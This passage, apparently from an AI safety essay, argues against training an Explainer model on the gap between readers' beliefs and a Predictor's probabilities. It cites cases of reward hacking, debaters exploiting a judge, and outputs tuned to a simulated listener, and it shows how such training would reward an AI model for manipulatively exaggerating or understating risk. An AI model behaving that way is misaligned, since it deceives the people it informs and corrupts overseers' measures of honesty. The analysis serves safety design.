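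However, Abdulhai and colleagues used the same score as the reward and as the measure of improvement, so some of the improvement may come from texts that suit the simulated listener rather than from greater honesty. The model's score on the sales task also fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Debate has a similar problem. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which debate training reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and another in which it improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

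A more basic objection is that an inaccurate text can produce an accurate belief. Suppose an engineer starts at odds of failure of 1 to 16 and is so sceptical of the system that any explanation moves their log-odds only half as far as it should. To bring this engineer to the correct odds of 1 to 2 (33%), the Explainer has to argue as if the odds were 4 to 1 (80%). An honest explanation would leave the engineer at about 15%. Training on the gap would therefore reward the Explainer for exaggerating the risk to sceptical readers and understating it to nervous ones.

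It would also produce a component that is good at persuading people of whatever probability it is given. If the Predictor is wrong about the seal, the engineer will believe the mistake more firmly, and anyone who can change the target can use the component to persuade people of something else. The safety theorem doesn't cover this, because it applies only to the Predictor, not to agents that developers build around it.

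For a system whose main attraction is that nothing in it has learned to influence people, the case against training on the gap seems stronger, especially since templates and release tests may provide much of the benefit. Developers who do train on it should use a separate writer that proposes no statements to the Predictor, and let no training signal pass between the two. They should also evaluate the results with human readers whose answers weren't used in training, and ask those readers about the seal as well as the chance of failure.
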